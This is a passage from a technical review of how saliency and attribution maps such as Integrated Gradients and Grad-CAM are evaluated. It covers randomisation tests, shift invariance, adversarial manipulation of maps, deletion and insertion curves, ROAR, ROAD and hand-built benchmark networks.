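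Measuring the rise in complexity should remove the advantage of pure noise. A map of random numbers is already highly complex before the weights are randomised, so its complexity can hardly rise. Complexity does rise when a map that concentrates on a few regions breaks up into scattered dots. An earlier workshop version, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023), reports that both repairs make the test more reliable. But neither repair can show that a map marks the right pixels. If the complexity measure ignores where the pixels are, the mirrored version of Integrated Gradients would be exactly as complex as the original and would get the same result from Efficient MPRT.

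Binder and colleagues suggest other ways to fix the test. Researchers could compare only the parts of the image that the network responds to, or leave out what passes through skip connections. They could also randomise from the input upwards, which removes the strong activations that otherwise survive. Some of these fixes have to be adapted to a particular architecture, whereas the original test works for any network.

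The original test remains in wide use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it among the measures of fidelity and lists versions that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. Two papers from 2026 show how researchers now allow for the criticism:

- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three dense layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as a complementary check. The convolutional layers stay as trained, so even a faithful map may keep some of its structure.
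- *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all convolutional and dense layers and leaves out SSIM on purpose, citing Binder and colleagues. It uses unsigned rank correlation and HOG similarity instead. This only partly answers the objection, since noise also does well on rank correlation and taking absolute values hides changes of sign.

The choice of measure can still reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer that produces its own explanation maps, used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. After full randomisation, Integrated Gradients changed the most of the methods tested, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. The transformer's own maps had a similarity of 0.963, a clear failure by this measure. However, their ranking of the image patches correlated negatively with the original ranking, and the top 10% of patches overlapped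 by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

This can happen because the values of a smooth, non-negative map are all fairly similar. For example, the lists (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although their rankings are opposite. Grad-CAM maps are also smooth and non-negative, so a high cosine similarity alone does not show that Grad-CAM has failed the test.

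## Can the maps change while the prediction stays the same?

Randomising the weights ruins the predictions, so a faithful map should change too. But maps can also change when the predictions stay the same, which a reader would not expect. Researchers have found four kinds of alteration that cause this: shifting the numbers that encode the input, raising all the logits together, changing an image imperceptibly, and retraining the network to produce misleading maps.

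### A shift in the inputs

Suppose a linear model computes the score 2x, so an input of x = 1 scores 2. Suppose we then add 3 to every input and subtract 6 from the model's bias to compensate. The model now computes 2x − 6 and the input is 4, so the score is still 2.

| | Before the shift | After, baseline still 0 | After, baseline moved to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Score at the input | 2 | 2 | 2 |
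| Score at the baseline | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 |

The attribution of 8 satisfies completeness, since the score rises from −6 to 2. But 0 in the new encoding corresponds to −3 in the old one, so the method is now comparing the input with a different baseline.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, using a classifier of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They built a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing only the biases of the first layer. The two networks make the same predictions, with 98.3% accuracy. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the two networks' maps should therefore be identical, a requirement they call input invariance.

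| Method | Same shift for every pixel | Different shift for each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | Different map | Different map |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of the lowest pixel value | Same map | Different map |

A baseline of zeros fails because it is a black image for the first network and a white one for the second. A baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the data moves with a uniform shift, so it is black for both networks.

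The last column comes from adding a fixed pattern, such as a checkerboard, to every image. A baseline with the same value at every pixel can't match a shift that varies between pixels. If two pixels each have weight 2 and value 1, and the pattern adds 3 to the first, their attributions against a baseline of (0, 0) change from 2 and 2 to 8 and 2. Kindermans and colleagues designed a pattern that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit. They point out that a person would notice the cat, but might not notice a similar artefact in a model of sound or language.

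For Integrated Gradients, the fault lies in how the user sets the baseline. If the user shifts the baseline by the same amount as the data, the difference x − x′ and the gradients along the line stay the same, and so do the attributions. This holds for any network whose biases cancel the shift. It is easy to leave the baseline unshifted by mistake, because image software often subtracts the average colour of the training data, after which a baseline of zeros is greyish instead of black. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to remove known shifts, but acknowledge that this would not cover every transformation. Adding noise to the input and averaging the maps doesn't help, because every noisy copy still contains the shift.

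Grad-CAM passes this test because the biases cancel the shift before it reaches the feature maps. But shifting the feature maps themselves can change the Grad-CAM heatmap. In the earlier pooling-head example, the weighted sum before the ReLU was [0.5, −0.75; −0.25, 1]. Suppose a rewritten network adds 1 to every activation of the first feature map and subtracts 2 from the logit to compensate. The weighted sum rises by 0.5 everywhere, to [1, −0.25; 0.25, 1.5], so the bottom left position now appears in the heatmap, although the score is the same for every image.

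### A shift in the logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. However, the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of the added function.

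Suppose the cat logit is 2x₁ and the dog logit is x₂, with the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. Adding 10x₃ to both logits has these effects on Integrated Gradients:

| Score being explained | Original attributions | After adding 10x₃ to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 10 |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | 2, −1, 0 | 2, −1, 0 |
| Cat probability | 0.46, −0.23, 0 | 0.46, −0.23, 0 |

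In the altered network, x₃ dominates the attributions for the cat logit, although it doesn't affect whether the network predicts "cat" or "dog". This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two networks compute different logits. The attributions describe the cat logit correctly, but a reader who wants to understand the classification needs attributions for a different quantity.

Grad-CAM normally uses logits, so the same argument applies to it. In the pooling-head example, the first class gave the two feature maps weights of 2 and −1, and the second class gave them −1 and 2. Adding 5 to both classes' weights for the second feature map raises both logits equally. The Grad-CAM map for the first class changes from [0.5, 0; 0, 1] to [0.5, 3; 1, 1]. Its largest value is now at the top right, the position that previously counted most strongly against the class. The second class's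 map also has its largest value there.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with heatmaps from the last convolutional layer. After the alteration, the maps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class, while the maps computed from probabilities did not change.

Probabilities are immune because of how softmax passes gradients back. If pᵢ is the probability of class i and zᵢ its logit, then

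∂pᵢ/∂x = pᵢ × (∂zᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x)

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the logits' gradients. Adding the same function to every logit adds that function's gradient to both terms in the brackets, so the added gradient cancels.

Explaining a probability or a logit difference also changes what the map explains. If fur raises the cat and dog logits equally, it gets no credit for the difference between them, but it would get credit for the difference between the cat and airliner logits. The user chooses the rival class for a logit difference, whereas the classes that the network considers most likely have the most influence on the explanation of a probability. Using probabilities also brings back the problem of tiny gradients when the network is nearly certain. This matters less for Grad-CAM, because scaling the map removes any factor common to all positions.

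*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods based on class activation maps performed better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients performed better with logits. It also notes that attribution research often does not distinguish clearly between the two.

It is less clear how often this problem arises without tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities near an input but very different logit gradients, though it doesn't measure how often this happens. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves note that logit gradients in ordinary networks are highly structured, which is puzzling if they could be almost anything.

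They suggest that a classifier implicitly models what images of each class look like. Up to a constant, the exponential of a class's logit can be treated as a measure of how likely an image is to occur together with that class. The gradient of the cat logit then shows which changes would make the picture a more typical cat image. To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that brought the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and explanatory, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Training that made the implicit model worse had the opposite effect. A clear map may therefore partly show what cats look like, including features that don't help the network tell cats from other classes.

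### Imperceptible changes to the image

The kind of optimisation that produces adversarial examples can also change the map while leaving the prediction the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most a fixed amount, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and kept only altered images with the same predicted class. One attack reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the centre of the map as far as possible. A third shifted the map towards a chosen region, and in a picture of a truck it moved the focus to a cloud above the truck.

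When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for each of the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Deliberate attacks were far more effective, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate. Counting how many pixels stay in the top 1,000 is a strict measure, though, because a pixel counts as lost even if its neighbour takes its place. They report that the random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

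Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map of one image imitate the map of another. They used gradient descent to alter the image, reducing both the distance between its map and the target map and the change in the network's output. In one demonstration, the target map was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six methods on VGG-16, including Integrated Gradients but not Grad-CAM, with 100 images for each method. The altered images looked very similar to the originals, their maps closely resembled the targets, and no predicted class changed. The median change in the output was around 0.001.

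Completeness does not prevent this, because it fixes only the total of the attributions. That total hardly changes if the scores at the input and the baseline hardly change, but an attack can still change the map by redistributing the total among the pixels.

### Why small changes can move the map so far

If the input changes by a small amount δ, the input gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives (the Hessian). In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient can't change. Ghorbani and colleagues use a score of g(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where g is a curved function, to show how the effect can grow with the number of features. If each feature moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in the gradient is proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n equal weights whose squares sum to 1, this sum is √n, or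 10 for 100 features and 100 for 10,000. Consistent with this, the maps of small CIFAR-10 images were harder to manipulate than those of ImageNet photographs.

This one-layer model can't explain how importance shifts from one feature to another. It multiplies every feature's gradient by the same factor, so the map looks identical after scaling. For importance to shift, a network needs several units with different weights. In such networks, the changes that affect the map most can also differ from those that affect the prediction most, which lets an attacker alter one without the other.

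Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but if the surface bends, the gradient changes direction. Moving a distance of 0.1 along a circle turns the perpendicular by about 0.6 degrees if the radius is 10, and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1. They prove that between two points on the surface, the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface.

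In a ReLU network, these surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite. Replacing each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)), rounds the edges, and a smaller β rounds them more. Between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.475 to 0.525.

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore propose keeping ReLU for predictions but replacing it with softplus, with β around 1, when computing the maps. This recovered the original maps of the manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate directly. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, had a similar effect but typically needs 10 to 50 gradient calculations, while softplus needs one.

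Smoothing has drawbacks that stability scores don't measure. With β = 1, the softplus network is a noticeably different function from the ReLU network that makes the predictions, so its gradients explain the original network only approximately. Dombrowski and colleagues also observed that, as β falls, gradient maps look more like those of Guided Backpropagation and some other methods. Guided Backpropagation can produce almost the same map from random weights as from trained ones, so a stable map still needs a randomisation test.

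### Networks retrained to mislead

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) changed the network rather than the images. They further trained three ImageNet classifiers to produce misleading maps while still classifying images correctly. Top-1 accuracy fell by about two percentage points and top-5 accuracy by about one. Yet the Grad-CAM maps became misleading for most of the 10,000 validation images they checked, including images the altered networks had not seen in training. Some networks' maps highlighted the frame of the picture regardless of its content. In others, the map for "elephant" marked a fire engine in the same picture, though this manipulation largely failed on one of the three classifiers.

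The further training might have changed what the networks rely on, so the new maps could be accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this for one altered network by disturbing pixels in order of importance. When they took the order from the original network's map, the disturbance affected the original and altered networks almost equally. When they took it from the altered network's own map, the disturbance had less effect than disturbing pixels in a random order. This suggests that the altered network still used much the same parts of the images and that its map was wrong.

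Their motivating example is a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race or sex, and who manipulates the model to hide this from a regulator instead of fixing it. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests, so passing them does not protect a method against such manipulation. An auditor who receives only the finished model can't take a reassuring heatmap as evidence that the model is unbiased. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, and Heo and colleagues could produce convincing false maps for it only by giving up about ten percentage points of top-5 accuracy.

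### Is the method or the network at fault?

If two networks give the same score for every input but get different maps, the method is at fault, assuming the score is the number the reader cares about. Someone can create such a pair by adding a constant to a feature map and cancelling it in the logit. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) accepts that Grad-CAM is useful for normally trained networks, but argues that manipulated networks with almost the same performance are valid models and should have valid explanations too. It adds that ordinary training might produce such a network by accident.

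Small changes to an image are a harder case, because the network's gradients differ between the original and the changed image. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the method works correctly and that the network is fragile. Results from Chen and colleagues support this in part. They applied Integrated Gradients to a photograph of a flower before and after an attack. With an ordinary network, only 0.1% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. With two networks trained to have stable attributions, 58.8% and 60.1% stayed. The method was the same each time, so much of the instability came from the network.

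But the choice of method matters even when the network is fixed. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), a tiny change in the input made Integrated Gradients switch all the credit from one feature to the other, while the Shapley–Shubik attributions barely changed.

A map can therefore show the gradients correctly and still mislead someone who wants to know which object the network relied on. To check this in the truck example, one could cover the truck and the cloud separately in the altered image. If the score drops only when the truck is covered, the map is misleading in that sense. If it also drops when the cloud is covered, the alteration has changed what the network depends on, and the map shows a real weakness.

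### When the prediction changes and the map does not

The reverse problem can also occur with Grad-CAM, when the prediction changes but the maps still locate the same objects. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network classified it as an "airliner". The probability of "boxer" (the dog) fell from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" from 0.1 to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the maps still located both animals.

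Selvaraju and colleagues call this robustness, which is fair if the map is meant to find the dog, but it looks like insensitivity if the map is meant to explain the network's answer. One defence is that each map explains the logit of its own class, and the probability of "boxer" can collapse merely because the airliner logit rises. The evidence for "boxer" might then be unchanged, and a faithful map of that evidence might be unchanged too.

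Given the published probabilities, this can't be the whole explanation. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, regardless of the other classes' logits. Before the attack, the boxer logit was about 1.4 above the tiger cat logit, and afterwards it was about 8.7 below. The difference changed by about 10, so at least one of the two logits must have moved by 5 or more, yet the maps still located both animals.

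Grad-CAM's ReLU can hide a change of this size. In the pooling-head example, the score was the sum of the four values [0.5, −0.75; −0.25, 1]. If an attack raised the second feature map's two activations from 3 and 1 to 32 and 10, the values would become [0.5, −8; −2.5, 1] and the score would fall from 0.5 to −9. The ReLU would still set the negative values to zero, so the final map would not change. VGG-16 has dense layers instead of a pooling head, so this example shows only one way the maps could have stayed the same. To investigate the false answer, it would be better to compute the map for "airliner" and the counterfactual map for "boxer".

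Maps that are insensitive to the prediction can still depend on the class the user selects. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study, compared ordinary Grad-CAM maps with a version averaged over all the classes. Removing image patches in the order given by the ordinary maps lowered the network's confidence faster. Confidence averaged 0.336 over the whole process, compared with 0.475 for the averaged maps and 0.512 for a random order. The chosen class therefore seems to add useful information, although the averaged version also used absolute gradients in place of the ReLU, which may account for part of the gap.

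## Do the highlighted inputs matter to the prediction?

If a map marks the pixels a prediction depends on, removing those pixels should change the prediction more than removing others. Researchers test this by altering pixels in the order the map ranks them and recording the network's output at each step, while keeping its weights fixed.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test works as follows:

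1. Rank the pixels or patches from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Remove the top few per cent, for example by setting them to zero, and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Repeat until nothing is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction removed and measure the area under the curve.

A small area means the probability fell early, which is a good result for the map. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

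Suppose an image has four patches. The network gives the empty image a probability of 0.1. Patch A adds 0.4, B adds 0.3, C adds 0.1 and D adds nothing.

| Test and order | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Deletion: D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| Insertion: A, B, C, D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |

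Random orders give an average area of 0.5 in both tests. That average depends on the network. If the empty image had a probability of 0.5, random deletion would give an average area of 0.7. An area therefore means little until we compare it with the average for random orders on the same network. The area also depends only on the order of the attributions, not their size.

Deletion and insertion scores can conflict when evidence is redundant, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency did for the review classifier in the first section. If either of two inputs, A or B, is enough for a high probability, a map that ranks A first and B last gets the best possible insertion area but the worst possible deletion area.

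### Grad-CAM and occlusion

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps, which they made by covering one patch of an image at a time and recording how much the score changed. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

Both figures are low. Assuming the values in the two maps are jointly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.254 means that two randomly chosen patches come in the same order in both maps about 59% of the time. The figure for Guided Backpropagation is 56%, and guessing would give 50%. Grad-CAM therefore did better than Guided Backpropagation, but its order was a poor guide to the effect of covering a patch.

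The rank correlation may somewhat understate the agreement between the maps. Many background patches have almost no effect on the score, so their order in the occlusion map is largely arbitrary, yet they count as much as the patches on the object. Covering patches one at a time also misses redundant evidence. Neither problem would explain all of the disagreement unless most patches were affected.

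### The damage done by removal

The main objection to these tests is that the predicted probability may fall just because the damaged image is unlike the training data.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much this can matter. It tests a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant), using 116 test scans and four ways of removing a patch. Three of them replace the patch with a constant: a value far below anything in the test scans ("black"), a value far above ("white"), or the lowest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer's attention calculation, so the network computes its output without it. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better:

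| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's area hardly varies between the columns, but the area for a random order does. Grad-CAM beats a random order by only 0.008 with black patches, compared with 0.176 with attention masking. The random area with black patches is close to one third, the average probability that guessing among three classes would give, which suggests that the first few black patches ruined the prediction wherever they were. Testing with black patches alone would have made the maps seem almost worthless.

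*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* prefers attention masking because it leaves the remaining image unchanged and separates the methods more clearly. The first reason is stronger, since a test can separate methods clearly and still rank them wrongly. The best method also depends on how much of the curve is included. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout (which combines attention weights from all layers with gradients) tie at 0.336 over the whole curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout leads by 0.110 to 0.117 over the first 30% of removals. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

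### Retraining the network: ROAR

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to control for the damage that removing pixels does to an image. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, so the altered test images resemble its training data. If accuracy on the altered test images is much lower than when randomly chosen pixels are replaced instead, the highest-ranked pixels carried information about the class.

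On large photograph datasets, removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest and then retraining the network reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels did. The same was true of the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation. Averaging the squared attributions over many noisy copies of each image produced rankings that were clearly better than random.

Unlike a deletion test, ROAR trains a new network, so it measures whether that network can classify accurately without the highlighted pixels rather than whether the original network used them. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, and a faithful map highlights the snow. Once the snow is removed, a new network can learn to recognise wolves by their faces and remain accurate, so the map scores poorly even though it is faithful.

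The holes can also reveal the class. If the pixels a map ranks highest cover a bird exactly, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to read the class from that shape. Accuracy then stays high even though every pixel of the bird is gone. ROAR's result for Integrated Gradients is therefore evidence that the method's top-ranked pixels were not indispensable to the task, but they may still have been important to the network being explained.

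### Replacements that are harder to detect: ROAD

Yao Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias) in 2022. It keeps the original network, so no new one is needed, and replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Where a whole region is missing, the method solves for all the unknown pixels together. For example, in a row with values 0.2, ?, ?, 0.8, the missing values become 0.4 and 0.6, since each is then the average of its two neighbours. This leaves no sharp-edged hole to disturb the network or reveal the shape of the removed region.

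ROAD replaces the highlighted pixels with plausible values based on their surroundings, then measures whether the original network still makes the same prediction. The drawback is that the surroundings can contain the same evidence. For example, if a map highlights the centre of a large patch of fur, the replacement will also look like fur.

A similar effect may explain why the methods ranked differently in the silicon-wafer study when Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero. The deletion area for Attention Rollout rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on a ResNet became the best method, with an area of 0.559. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the network to recognise. Zero also has a natural meaning on a wafer map because it is the background value.

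Removing an input means replacing it with a reference value, and as with the baseline in Integrated Gradients, the choice of value affects what we measure. We can set a pixel to zero to measure the effect of leaving that place empty, or blur it to measure the effect of losing fine detail.

### When Grad-CAM does no better than chance

The wafer study also provides one of the clearest negative results for Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues trained networks to distinguish nine classes of wafer, eight with defect patterns and one without, and compared each map's order with a random one on 198 test images. They also used RISE, which applies 4,000 random masks to the image and averages them, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. The deletion areas, with pixels set to zero, were:

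| Network | Map | Random order | Map's order | RISE's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Grad-CAM | 0.498 | 0.486 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.130 |
| Vision transformer | Attention Rollout | 0.480 | 0.221 | 0.093 |

Grad-CAM was slightly better than chance on one network and slightly worse on the other. The areas vary so much between images (with a standard deviation of about 0.27) that both differences could be accidental. RISE did better than the other maps, which shows that a better order was possible. The deletion test may exaggerate RISE's lead, though, because RISE finds important pixels by masking them, which is nearly what the test does.

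The heatmaps suggest that Grad-CAM failed because it did not locate the defects. On the ResNet, it highlighted almost the same patch in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. The rank correlation between the heatmap values and the defective pixels averaged 0.037 for the ResNet and 0.015 for the DenseNet. Some maps were blank because the ReLU had set every value to zero. Jia and colleagues checked that the gradients were not zero and that they had used the logit of the predicted class, so a simple programming error is unlikely.

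Applying Grad-CAM to the vision transformer in place of Attention Rollout raised the deletion area to 0.492, about the same as for a random order. The network was unchanged, so the increase came from the map. However, maps this coarse have little chance of finding a scratch on such small images. In the breast MRI study, which used finer maps and a gentler way of removing patches, Grad-CAM clearly beat a random order.

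### Better localisation without better faithfulness

A map that highlights the right object is not necessarily faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, using a ResNet-50 that classifies three types of brain tumour. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, split into five groups for cross-validation. One version of the network had ordinary training. The other had an additional training term that favours Grad-CAM maps that transform with the image, so that flipping a scan should flip its map. Training did not use tumour outlines for either version.

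| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | Better |
| Hottest pixel lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | Better |
| Share of heat in the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | Better |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Better |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | Worse |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | None |

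Both measures of localisation improved, but each of the three removal tests gave a different result. The deletion and insertion differences are no larger than the spread between the five groups of patients, so the safest reading is that faithfulness did not clearly change. The comparison also involves two different networks, so a higher deletion area may mean either that the map is worse or that the retrained network stays confident on damaged images. The reported scores are not enough to tell which.

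On these scans, a map that localises the tumour well might not be faithful to the network's prediction. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, yet the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in less than 13% of scans. If the networks used the surroundings, a map with better localisation would be less faithful.

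### Do better classifiers get better maps?

Maps might improve during training, since a weak classifier may rely on scattered, accidental cues. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*. They trained three types of convolutional network (VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes and saved each network at ten stages of training. This gave them 90 model states, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

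Göller and colleagues measured Grad-CAM's faithfulness as the correlation between features' importance on the map and the change in the prediction when those features are removed. Faithfulness showed no consistent trend with accuracy for any of the three architectures. The gains in faithfulness that they emphasise were for CRAFT explanations, which use recurring visual concepts to explain predictions, and appeared only on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny.

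As accuracy rose, the heat in the Grad-CAM maps became concentrated on fewer pixels, particularly for VGG16, so the maps looked more definite without becoming measurably more faithful. The maps of VGG16 and ResNet50 also became more sensitive to small changes in the image. (The abstract says that sensitivity fell for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but the detailed results contradict this.) The study is good evidence against assuming that an accurate network comes with a faithful heatmap, though a different removal test might have shown a trend.

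### A favourable case for Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients did much better on the weather model of Lucatelli and colleagues than it had in ROAR. The model takes in about 4.8 million numbers, grouped into 166 fields, such as temperature at a given height and time. For the same random and high-error forecasts as in their randomisation test, the researchers removed inputs in order of absolute attribution by setting them to their training average, then measured how far the forecast moved.

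Lucatelli and colleagues took two precautions that make the test more convincing. They never removed the latest value of the variable being forecast, because the model copies it directly to its output and any method that ranked it first would look faithful. They also compared the results with those from removing inputs in order of size, because a method might succeed merely by picking large numbers.

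For both sets of forecasts, removing inputs in the order given by Integrated Gradients changed the forecast more than removing them in either comparison order. When the researchers removed each of the 166 fields on its own, the changes in the forecast matched the fields' shares of the attribution better than they matched the size of the inputs. Gradient times input also performed well, with a fraction of the computation.

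Part of this success may come from how closely the test matched the method. Integrated Gradients used the long-term average of every field as its baseline, and the test removed inputs by setting them to nearly the same values. An average temperature is also an ordinary input for a weather model, whereas scattering black pixels over a photograph makes it unusual.

### Networks with known answers

In all these tests, researchers infer what a network relies on from its behaviour on altered inputs. Another approach, also used in *XAI-Units*, is to build a network whose workings are known in advance. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) does this for molecules. Each of its 14 networks detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds, and the researchers set every weight by hand. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules, so an attribution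 to an atom outside the motif cannot result from a shortcut learned in training.

The networks treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes that pass messages along the bonds. Setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as leaving it out, so zeros are a natural baseline and removing an atom doesn't create a strange input. A map counts as perfect if it ranks every atom in the motif above every atom outside it.

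When the output was capped at 1, Integrated Gradients was close to perfect overall and gave a perfect map for every tested molecule on 11 of the 14 networks. The input gradient and gradient times input did no better than chance on any of them, because the output stays flat at 1 once the network has detected the motif. Integrated Gradients was designed to solve this problem, known as saturation.

For the motif that Matuszek and colleagues call Pattern 4, however, only 964 of 1,137 maps were perfect. For Pattern 5, two of 31 maps failed. In one of those two, a carbon atom outside the motif got a higher attribution than some atoms in it, even though changing that carbon alone from absent to fully present never altered the output.

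### How an irrelevant atom gets credit

A small function reproduces the mechanism. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two atoms of a motif and x₃ a neighbour outside it, each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

f = min(1, x₁x₂(1 + x₃))

Whether or not the neighbour is present, f is 1 if both motif atoms are present and 0 if either is missing. The neighbour therefore makes no difference to f for any real molecule. It increases the quantity inside the brackets from 1 to 2, but f is capped at 1.

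Integrated Gradients moves all three atoms from 0 to 1 together. At position α on the path, the quantity before the cap is α²(1 + α), which reaches 1 at α ≈ 0.75. Before that point the cap has no effect and the slope for x₃ is α², so a little more of the neighbour would raise the output. Adding up the slopes along the path gives the neighbour an attribution of 0.14 and the two motif atoms 0.43 each. The three attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires.

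The same thing happens inside the Pattern 5 network. When all the atoms are at about 98% of full strength, the network is close to its decision threshold, and the extra carbon strengthens a chain of hidden units that pushes the output up. The credit correctly describes the function along the path, but molecules with atoms at 98% strength don't exist, and a chemist wants to know about real molecules.

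Matuszek and colleagues used this weakness to build a network that Integrated Gradients explains poorly. The target motif is a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. Their ordinary network for detecting it has one layer, and Integrated Gradients explained its predictions perfectly for all 9,999 test molecules. The altered version has six layers that repeatedly multiply the signals of neighbouring atoms. For real molecules these multiplications change nothing, and the network still detects the motif reliably. On the path, however, they make Integrated Gradients assign credit to neighbouring atoms, and only 7.6% of the maps were perfect.

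This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two networks differ on the fractional molecules along the path. Similarly, replacing the toy function with min(1, x₁x₂) changes no prediction for a real molecule, but the attributions become ½, ½ and 0. The axiom guarantees identical attributions only when two networks agree on every possible input, including inputs that never occur in practice.

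Matuszek and colleagues built a more conventional graph network by hand to detect molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbon–oxygen double bond. Integrated Gradients didn't produce a perfect map for any of 9,999 molecules. One reason is that this network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, so an oxygen atom looks the same as the baseline and gets no credit, like the blackbird's feathers against a black background.

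### Why rankings of methods do not transfer

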